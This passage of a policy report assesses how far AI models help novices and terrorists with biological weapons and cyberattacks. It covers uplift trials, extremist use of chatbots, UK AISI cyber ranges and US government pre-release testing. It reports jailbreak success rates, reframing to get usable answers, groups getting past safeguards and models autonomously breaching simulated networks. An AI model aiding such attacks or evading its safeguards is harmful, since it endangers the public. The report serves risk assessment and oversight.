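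Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet, without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Most participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and other fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The judges did not know which group each participant was in, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not later choose one that made the results look better.

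The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but they received only a goal for each task. They had to work out the method on their own, learn to use the equipment, and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try again as often as they liked. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask a human expert.

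| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Finished the core task that most people managed | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Finished that task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, by a margin of one person. It had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all 153 participants. The clearest sign of a benefit was on the core task that most people completed. Among those who attended nearly every session, the AI group's advantage on that task was unlikely to be due to chance. People with AI also completed it about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

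Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. Under the model, there was a 95% chance that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so AI could hinder novices or more than double their success rate. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered beforehand.

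They found more consistent signs of help when they looked at how far people got. They split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of these a larger share of the AI group completed the step. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step must already have passed the early ones. But partial progress could matter to a real attacker, who would not have to stop after eight weeks.

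Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The AI group did not neglect the tool, since it averaged 23 prompts a day and 60% of its members uploaded images for the models to examine. Heavier users did not do noticeably better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

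Under these conditions and with these models, the trial is stronger evidence against a dramatic effect than against a moderate one. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the participants had a legal laboratory, a stocked inventory and no reason to hide. It was harder in other ways, because a determined attacker could take more time, ask other people for help and hire someone with the right skills.

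Earlier hands-on studies can't settle the question. One is a pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory that also does biological research. Hong and colleagues say that such studies are rare, and that those before theirs had ten participants or fewer, ran only briefly, or both. Researchers can use studies that small to learn how to run a larger trial, but if two more people in a group of five succeed with AI than without it, the difference may only reflect who was in each group.

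### Larger gains on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when novices worked at a computer. They tackled eight sets of biology problems relevant to misuse, some of them exam questions and others long projects that required programming, with up to 13 hours for the most involved problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that interval is just above the top of Hong and colleagues' range.

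The study also compared novices using AI with an earlier baseline from experts on four sets of questions, and the novices did better on three. The experts had used the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The results are therefore weak evidence of how novices with AI would compare with experts with AI, whom a novice would have to replace if experts also use these tools.

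Zhang and colleagues used the companies' models with safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants still reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. This figure is self-reported and does not show that nine in ten people could get a model to help with an actual weapon.

The design has some weaknesses. Ten people without a scientific background answered the questions in six of the eight sets, so the headline figure depends a good deal on a few individuals, though each of the ten switched between AI and no AI from one task to the next and so served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical training and could program, did the two sets of longer projects, usually one each. Participants knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found some of the questions posted online.

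Other features of these studies may have made the benefit of AI look smaller than it was. In one of the longer projects, everyone received the scientific paper that contained the key method, so the group without AI didn't have to find it. Participants also often got less help from the models than they could have. The models often scored higher when they answered the questions alone than novices did when using them.

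AI companies have run similar trials. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. They also note that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with eight to ten participants. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports two more uplift trials in biology.

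### Why the results differ

Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, made by the same three companies, so better models do not explain the gap between their results. Safeguards do not explain it either, because the larger benefit appeared in the study where they were on.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Many of the questions in Zhang and colleagues' study present several statements and ask which are true, and the experts and models had to identify every true one. On a question with six statements, a random guess would be right one time in 64. When the starting score is low, a modest number of extra correct answers produces a large ratio. For example, a novice whose score rose from 5% to 20% would be four times as accurate but still wrong on 80% of the questions.

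Laboratory work also involves many steps, and a failure at any of them can spoil the result. A beginner with a 75% chance of getting each of ten steps right would finish the process about 5.6% of the time (0.75^10). If AI raised the chance at one step to 95%, the beginner would finish about 7.1% of the time. A test of that step alone would show a large improvement, but a trial of the whole process would need thousands of participants to detect it. AI would have to help with most of the steps, including the manual ones, before the overall success rate rose sharply.

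Some of those steps depend on the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses. Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked whether companies' biorisk evaluations measure the risk of someone making a weapon at all. Hong and colleagues cite their critique in arguing that benchmarks of knowledge and short computer tasks leave out the hands-on skill needed to carry out a procedure. Benchmarks also do not show whether a beginner would know what to ask.

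OpenAI tries to meet this objection with questions about failed experiments, which draw on experience that scientists have not published. The questions partly meet it, because a model that can diagnose a failure from a written description could replace some of the help an experienced colleague provides. But in the test, an expert has already noticed what matters and written it down. A beginner in the lab may not see that anything has gone wrong, or may leave out the detail that would have explained it.

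The models' mistakes, as well as participants' poor manual skills, caused problems in the laboratory trial. One of the core tasks depended heavily on analysis and design, which models can do on a screen, but they often produced incorrect designs and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner than those without it but were no more likely to order the right items. Novices could not easily tell a sound answer from a plausible mistake, so they carried the models' errors into their laboratory work.

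That source of failure could shrink as models improve, and it may already have done so. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and their successors can do more of the analysis without guidance, so it would matter less that an unskilled user is directing them. The need for manual skill would probably shrink more slowly.

None of these studies measured how a novice would do in a laboratory with Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra includes only simulated laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself, using harmless stand-ins. A simulation can test whether a model plans the steps correctly and reacts sensibly to the results it receives, but not whether a beginner would carry out the plan properly.

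Both trials also omit chemistry. This is a serious gap because tacit knowledge seems to matter less for chemical weapons than for biological ones, as Danzig argued after studying Aum. If so, good written advice could help a chemical attacker more than the biology laboratory trial would suggest, though other barriers, such as obtaining the materials, would remain. That possibility makes the reviewers' complaint that only three experts assessed Mythos 5.1 on chemical weapons more important.

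### Whether to study novices or trained people

Most published trials measure how much AI helps novices. This focus rests on the argument that a capability is more likely to be used when more people have it. Far more people lack advanced training than have it, and CB-1 and High both concern people of limited skill. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a growing number of people could gain enough rare knowledge to attempt serious misuse.

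The opposing view is that the people to worry about are those with relevant training, not complete beginners, who would probably fail even with good advice. Trained people start much closer to success, know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. The nonprofit SecureBio tested a model that OpenAI developed after GPT-5.4 and concluded that the model's potential to help expert actors with sophisticated planning remained a critical consideration. The model usually steered risky questions towards safer answers, but SecureBio had not tested systematically whether a determined user could get past its protections.

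Two historical cases give this view some support. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a specialist, while Aum's biological programme, led by someone from a related field, failed.

The uplift ratio measured in a trial is not enough to determine whether AI adds more danger by helping untrained people or trained ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 untrained people want to make a weapon and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, while ten trained people each have a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of successes is 0.01 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. If AI made each untrained person ten times as likely to succeed, it would add 0.09 expected successes. If it only doubled each trained person's chance, it would add 0.1, so the added danger would be about the same despite the much smaller ratio.

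The answer also depends on how many people in each group would attempt an attack, which laboratory trials cannot measure. Trained people with access to a laboratory have careers to lose and colleagues who may notice odd behaviour. A novice has less to lose professionally but needs premises, equipment and materials, and may attract attention while looking for them. If hardly any trained people want to cause mass casualties, even a large benefit to them from AI would add little risk.

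People use "novice" for different levels of training, which hides some of the disagreement. CB-1 refers to people with a basic technical background, which could mean an engineering graduate or a student partway through a biology degree. Hong and colleagues recruited many such students. They found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with the core task that most participants completed. But 84% of participants were in the lowest third of the experience scale, so the trial provides little evidence about people with real training.

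Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared practising biologists who had AI with similar biologists who did not. Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 came closer, because some of the teams were experts. But the estimates of time saved that Mowshowitz quotes are graders' and participants' judgements of how the work would have gone without the model. Such judgements can be very wrong. In the laboratory trial, the people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them, while the people who had it grew less so.

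A trial with trained people would be harder to run than one with novices. Qualified volunteers are scarcer and more expensive than undergraduates, and their prior knowledge varies more, so researchers would need careful matching or a large group to detect a modest effect. Tasks hard enough to challenge them would also be closer to real weapons work, which limits what researchers could safely set or publish. People trained in a related field may be the most useful group to study next. They are numerous, they resemble the staff Aum recruited, and they could attempt the same harmless tasks as the novices with a better chance of finishing them.

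## What AI offers a small group for cyberattacks and attack planning

Terrorists and lone attackers already use AI, so the evidence on attack planning includes real cases. Several attackers used chatbots before they struck, and an insurgency in Nigeria trained its members to use them. The best-documented cases were not cyberattacks, but AI's sharpest recent gains in government tests have been in hacking, and criminals have been quicker than terrorists to exploit them.

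### What attackers have used AI for

For several years extremist groups used AI mainly to make propaganda and attract recruits. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), a survey of the evidence by the German public broadcaster, describes videos, memes, podcasts and disinformation from supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda. During 2025, analysts at the publication Militant Wire saw a notable rise in cases where people used AI to research or prepare an attack. Such attacks or foiled plots took place in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria.

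Security agencies rarely release the details, so outsiders often learn that a suspect used a chatbot but not what it answered. Court records may reveal more. An expert told a British parliamentary inquiry in late 2025 that court filings increasingly include chat logs in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or for approval of their ideas.

| Case | What AI contributed, as far as outsiders know | Was the same help available elsewhere? |
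|---|---|---|
| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | ChatGPT helped the 16-year-old attacker write a manifesto | Yes. Attackers wrote manifestos long before chatbots existed |
| Palisades fire, California, 2025 | The man suspected of arson made images of burning cities and asked about legal responsibility for an accidental fire | Yes, and nobody needs either to start a fire |
| School shooting in British Columbia, Canada, February 2026 | The 18-year-old attacker had used ChatGPT in ways the province calls violent | Unclear. The province's planned lawsuit concerns OpenAI's failure to report the activity |
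| JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali | Researchers believe that AI helped the group modify drones | At least partly. Islamic State was using modified drones by 2017 |
| Boko Haram's two factions, Nigeria | Former members describe help with planning, weapons, secrecy and reviewing missions | Partly. The group had bomb-makers and outside trainers |

In the three cases involving individuals, AI is not known to have made much difference to the violence itself. The Canadian case also shows that conversations with a hosted chatbot leave a record that the provider could act on.

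The Nigerian case is the most serious. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They described using AI at every stage of an operation, from planning to the review afterwards. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that Juelich told the news agency AFP the factions had "really institutionalised it", with dedicated units and training in how to use chatbots. The former members named products from several American companies and the Chinese company DeepSeek. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that AI helped users plan attacks and design explosive devices, and that they got past some of the safeguards.

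These interviews show that an armed group can adopt AI as an organisation. They are weaker evidence of how much the group gained, because former members can describe what they found useful but cannot know how the same operations would have gone without AI. Boko Haram bombed the United Nations offices in Abuja in 2011, eleven years before ChatGPT appeared, so it did not need a chatbot to learn bomb-making. AI may have saved its specialists time or let less skilled members do some of their work.

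Juelich held most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024 and some in 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026). The members were therefore describing models much weaker than today's. Hersman, an expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, considers such testimony imperfect on its own but very valuable when combined with other intelligence. Hersman proposes a centre where officials with security clearance and AI company representatives could share what they know about how extremist groups use AI.

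### Whether a search engine would have done as well

Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog supported by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, sent 27 chatbot models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to measure how often they give extremists useful answers. DW reports that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, and that the share rose to 42% when the researchers framed the same requests differently. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons.

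The 32% is a share of requests, not of chatbots, and it doesn't measure uplift. Adam Hadley, the watchdog's director, accepts that a determined person will find most information eventually. He worries that people who lacked the time or ability can now get further and faster, and that a chatbot can act as a "coach" where a manual cannot. Kempkey and colleagues describe the same advantage over printed instructions, but no published trial has measured it for attack planning.

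Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, sees chatbots taking over part of the work of "virtual planners". These were people in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers abroad through social media and encouraged them to attack. A lone attacker who turns to a chatbot instead avoids contact with a known militant. But Dass doesn't think AI has replaced the human planners.

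Dass also doubts that AI will make attacks more numerous or more successful, but expects more of them to involve AI. That could happen even if AI gave plotters no help. If half of all adults used chatbots and plotters were no different from anyone else, about ten of every 20 plots would involve someone who had used a chatbot. A count of plots that involve AI is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless investigators also establish what the AI contributed.

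AI might affect the number of attempted attacks by influencing people before they start planning. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, told DW that chatbots can validate people's grievances and encourage their existing beliefs. Klein sees no clear evidence that this is creating more terrorists. But many of the people extremists are radicalising in Europe and the United States are teenagers or children, according to Hadley, and chatbots are already part of many teenagers' lives.

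Klein and a Moonshot colleague, Yuri Neves, found channels on the messaging app Telegram where some supporters of extremist groups swapped prompts to get more out of AI and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. An Islamic State media outlet published its own guidance on AI in 2025. People who have to share a subscription are not well-funded attackers, and the sharing suggests broad interest more than advanced skill.

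Kempkey and colleagues expect help with planning to have less effect on the severity of attacks, because the physical obstacles to carrying one out remain. Better planning might help someone with a knife reach a target, but the knife still limits how many people they can hurt.

### How well models can attack a network unaided

Hacking is different because a model can carry out the attack as well as advise on it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that testers build for a model to break into. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had defeated the institute's hardest range so far in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

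The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing and building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and experts from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Each model received one objective, to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and had to work out how to do so without human help. The models ran experiments on the defences, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

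GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of only 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20 if the runs were independent.

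Eight months earlier, the best result on UK AISI's ranges was much more modest. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
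|---|---|---|
| Type of network | Small and weakly defended | Small but hardened |
| Did the builders plant a way in? | Yes | No |
| Did anyone defend it during the test? | No | No, though automated protection ran on the machines |
| Successful runs | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra: all 11 it completed; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

The ranges differ too much for a single figure to express the improvement, but the newer models are clearly better because they succeeded more often against a harder target. Mythos Preview had itself been a large advance. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, and solved 73% of expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025.

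The conditions of the December test limit what can be inferred from it about real attacks. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released model. No security staff or defensive AI responded to the intrusion. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, also reports that a setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The machines lacked the newest security updates, and one standard protection was off for technical reasons.

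Other features could have made the test harder than a real attack. The simulated company had no staff to deceive and none of the old, forgotten equipment that builds up in real networks. The institute also thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. But it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That might depend on the attacker's skill, since experienced hackers might steer a model towards targets it would not reach alone, while amateurs might be able to do little more than start it and wait.

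OpenAI rates both models as Critical, its highest level, for cyber ability. It reserves this level for models that, without a person directing each step, can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. The institute considers its results consistent with that rating, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risks for every organisation.

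The security company Irregular found a similar rise when it tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, Elite.

Progress has also been speeding up. UK AISI estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The change raises the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded even the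 faster trend.

### How these abilities reach attackers

A small group without inside access would have to get past the safeguards on a hosted model or find a comparable model whose weights it can download. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to obtain forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can send many requests, but each one gives the company another chance to notice the account, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

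Open-weight models are not far behind closed models on cyber tasks. UK AISI found that two of the leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on these tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap held, anyone could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. This is only a projection, and AISI cautions that its comparison cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps in ability.

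Criminals already use existing AI models in cyberattacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers use software that security professionals created to test their own defences, and run it with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use one of these tools, which was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

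According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new, and the tools give them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already obtain. AI does add speed and persistence at low cost. Software can search a network exhaustively, learn from each failure and repeat the process against many organisations at once. The software is also easy to detect, at least for now, and basic security measures would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency has seen.

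This uplift differs from the kind in the biology trials. With AI, a criminal who could already break into one company can now try hundreds, so the number of attempts rises even if the chance of success in each one stays the same. Each extra attempt gives the criminal another chance of payment, but a terrorist group trying to reach one particular target would gain less from being able to attack many.

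### Why terrorists may not follow criminals

At $168 a run, cost would hardly deter even a small group from using a model. A hundred runs like those in the December test would cost about $16,800. The group could save even more by not having to recruit or hire experienced hackers. The argument from numbers would be especially strong if access spread widely, because each person or group with access could launch many attacks.

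Terrorist groups have nevertheless rarely chosen cyberattacks, and easier hacking may not change that. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors, but highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient. Criminals can make money from a stolen database, but terrorists usually want visible violence and public fear, and locking a company's computers provides little of either.

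Past restraint is ambiguous evidence, however, as it is for chemical and biological weapons. Groups may have avoided hacking because it didn't suit their aims or because they couldn't do it well, and better AI would remove only the second obstacle. A group that learned to extort companies by hacking could also spend the money on weapons for conventional attacks. The most likely terrorist use of these abilities may therefore look much like ordinary cybercrime.

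Killing people with a cyberattack is harder than stealing from them. An attacker has to get from an office network to the equipment that controls a physical process, understand that process, and overcome the safety systems and staff meant to prevent accidents. UK AISI built a range called Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial control systems. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its industrial skills. A newer version later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

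Models can therefore now carry out the industrial part of an attack, at least in simulation. A real plant has operators who may notice a problem and take manual control, and its equipment may differ from anything the model has seen. Some attacks could hurt people without touching industrial equipment. For instance, a hospital that loses its computers may have to postpone treatment. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, though the warning covers states and criminals as well as terrorists.

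### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who could repair them. This is the main reason to think that better AI need not make computer networks less safe. Biology has no close equivalent, because the human body can't be updated like software. There is already evidence of this benefit. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, describes technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand in one month.

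Defenders still have to install the repairs, while attackers can point a model at a network without worrying about disrupting it. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely and autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on. Martin (2026) adds in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four leading companies had reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

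If AI makes an attacker better at finding flaws in a network, the defender may have to repair most of them to be safer than before, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a network has 20 hidden flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 5% chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If AI raises the attacker's chance to 20% per flaw while the defender repairs half of them, the chance of finding at least one rises to 89%. The defender would have to repair 16 of the 20 to get below the original 64%, which would lower the chance to 59%.

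Attacks have not grown as fast as the discovery of flaws. In September and at the start of November, officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of repairs. The increase the NCSC reported later in November was in attacks involving AI, so it could partly reflect existing criminals changing their methods. Horne nevertheless expects an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

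How quickly the weakest organisations improve their defences matters most for terrorism. An attacker who wants to frighten the public can target a small hospital or water company instead of a bank with a large security team. Such organisations often have the least money and staff for defence. *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, has begun to offer infrastructure operators free AI scanning for flaws. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, urges companies and governments to repair the most important flaws together and then deploy AI that watches for new ones, ideally within months.

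Developers can give defenders a head start by offering them a new model before releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The advantage lasts only until attackers can use a similar model. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the leading models, a small utility would have less than a year to find the flaws in its systems, get fixes from its suppliers and install them without interrupting service.

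## How governments test AI models before release today

Anthropic itself decided who would see Claude Mythos Preview first when it gave defenders a head start with the model. The American and British governments also want to see powerful models early, and so far they have relied mainly on agreements with developers. In the United States, CAISI tests models for several kinds of risk. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Britain has one main testing body, UK AISI.

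### CAISI and its agreements with developers

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the new name as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security". His department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre kept testing models, according to Axios, although many people had expected it to give up safety work and promote the industry.

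OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first security testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, and by then CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the new administration's priorities. The five companies did not include Meta, whose Llama 4 anyone can download, although SecureWorld wrote that every major American frontier developer now took part.

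CAISI has access to models before and after public release, and frequently gets versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government scientists could use questions based on secret knowledge of weapons that they could not safely show to a company.

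CAISI lacks some of the expertise this work requires, so it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which specialists elsewhere in government give advice, some of whom also join the evaluations. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, these specialists come from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department is relevant because it oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, whose scientists ran one of the early trials of AI help in biology.

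By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that had not yet been released. The total is hard to interpret because it does not separate tests before release from tests afterwards, and several evaluations may concern the same model. SecureWorld suggests a better measure, namely whether the assessments change what companies release. There is some evidence that they do, since earlier work with CAISI exposed ways around Anthropic's safety mechanisms, which the company then repaired.

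CAISI cannot block a model's release, however. NIST says the agreements are for sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and foreign competition. If CAISI found that a model gave novices serious help with a weapon, it could tell the developer and other agencies, but under the agreements as NIST describes them, the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

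CAISI's position is also insecure. SecureWorld reported in May that it had no permanent legal standing, so a future administration could probably reorganise it without asking Congress. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, was director for four days before officials forced him out over his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him.

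CAISI used to publish some of its work, including a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on nine public benchmarks in subjects from cybersecurity to mathematics. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order. Senator Budd raised the news reports in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI continued to test models during the reported pause in publication. TRAINS has not disclosed which tests it uses.

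### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft would have asked developers to give the government 90 days with a new model. Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The final order limits the government's time with a model to 30 days. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the earlier draft, as saying the shorter period lets companies take part without delaying their releases.

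Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The results determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting CISA, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others.

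The other is a voluntary framework for developers, which works in this order:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

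Under the order, the 30-day period in the second step comes before the release to partners, although news reports often describe it as a preview before public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. The government's period would start on 30 January at the earliest and end before March, two months before the public launch. The model and its safeguards might change during those two months. For Claude Mythos Preview, the period would have ended before Project Glasswing began in April 2026.

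Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave officials three days would still comply with the wording. A month is ample time to run existing tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to complete UK AISI's hardest cyber range. But that range took five months to build, so a month is too short to design a comparable test from scratch.

Small hospitals and utilities struggle to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools, and the step involving partners addresses this problem. In the order, Trump also told agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI defences, including covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. The order is therefore as much about using powerful models for defence as about testing them.

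Developers can decline to take part in the program but cannot refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, has pointed out. The designation carries no penalty under the order. Developers may not learn how their model scored, because officials share the assessments only "as appropriate".

Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model. Compulsory testing would need another legal basis, but the clause does not limit Congress or cancel the government's powers under other laws. Within a fortnight of the order, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5, a step that the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls chaotic. American officials could therefore force a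 model off the market after its release, though they could not insist on seeing it beforehand.

### A cyber threshold for a partly biological danger

The benchmark in the order measures only cyber abilities, while much of the concern about terrorists is about biological weapons.

A cyber threshold will probably catch many models that are strong in biology, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has the company's highest rating for cyber ability and a High rating for biology. But a model trained specifically for biological research might be poor at hacking and fall well below the threshold, even if it could greatly help someone make a weapon.

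Even when a model passes the threshold, the score doesn't measure its abilities in biology. Officials who received access could also run biological tests, which the order neither forbids nor requires. The NSA's expertise is in codes and computer networks. Other parts of government, including several of the agencies that contribute to TRAINS, have the knowledge of pathogens and chemical agents. For now, US government testing for biological danger therefore depends mainly on CAISI's agreements, which have even less presidential backing than the order provides for cyber testing.

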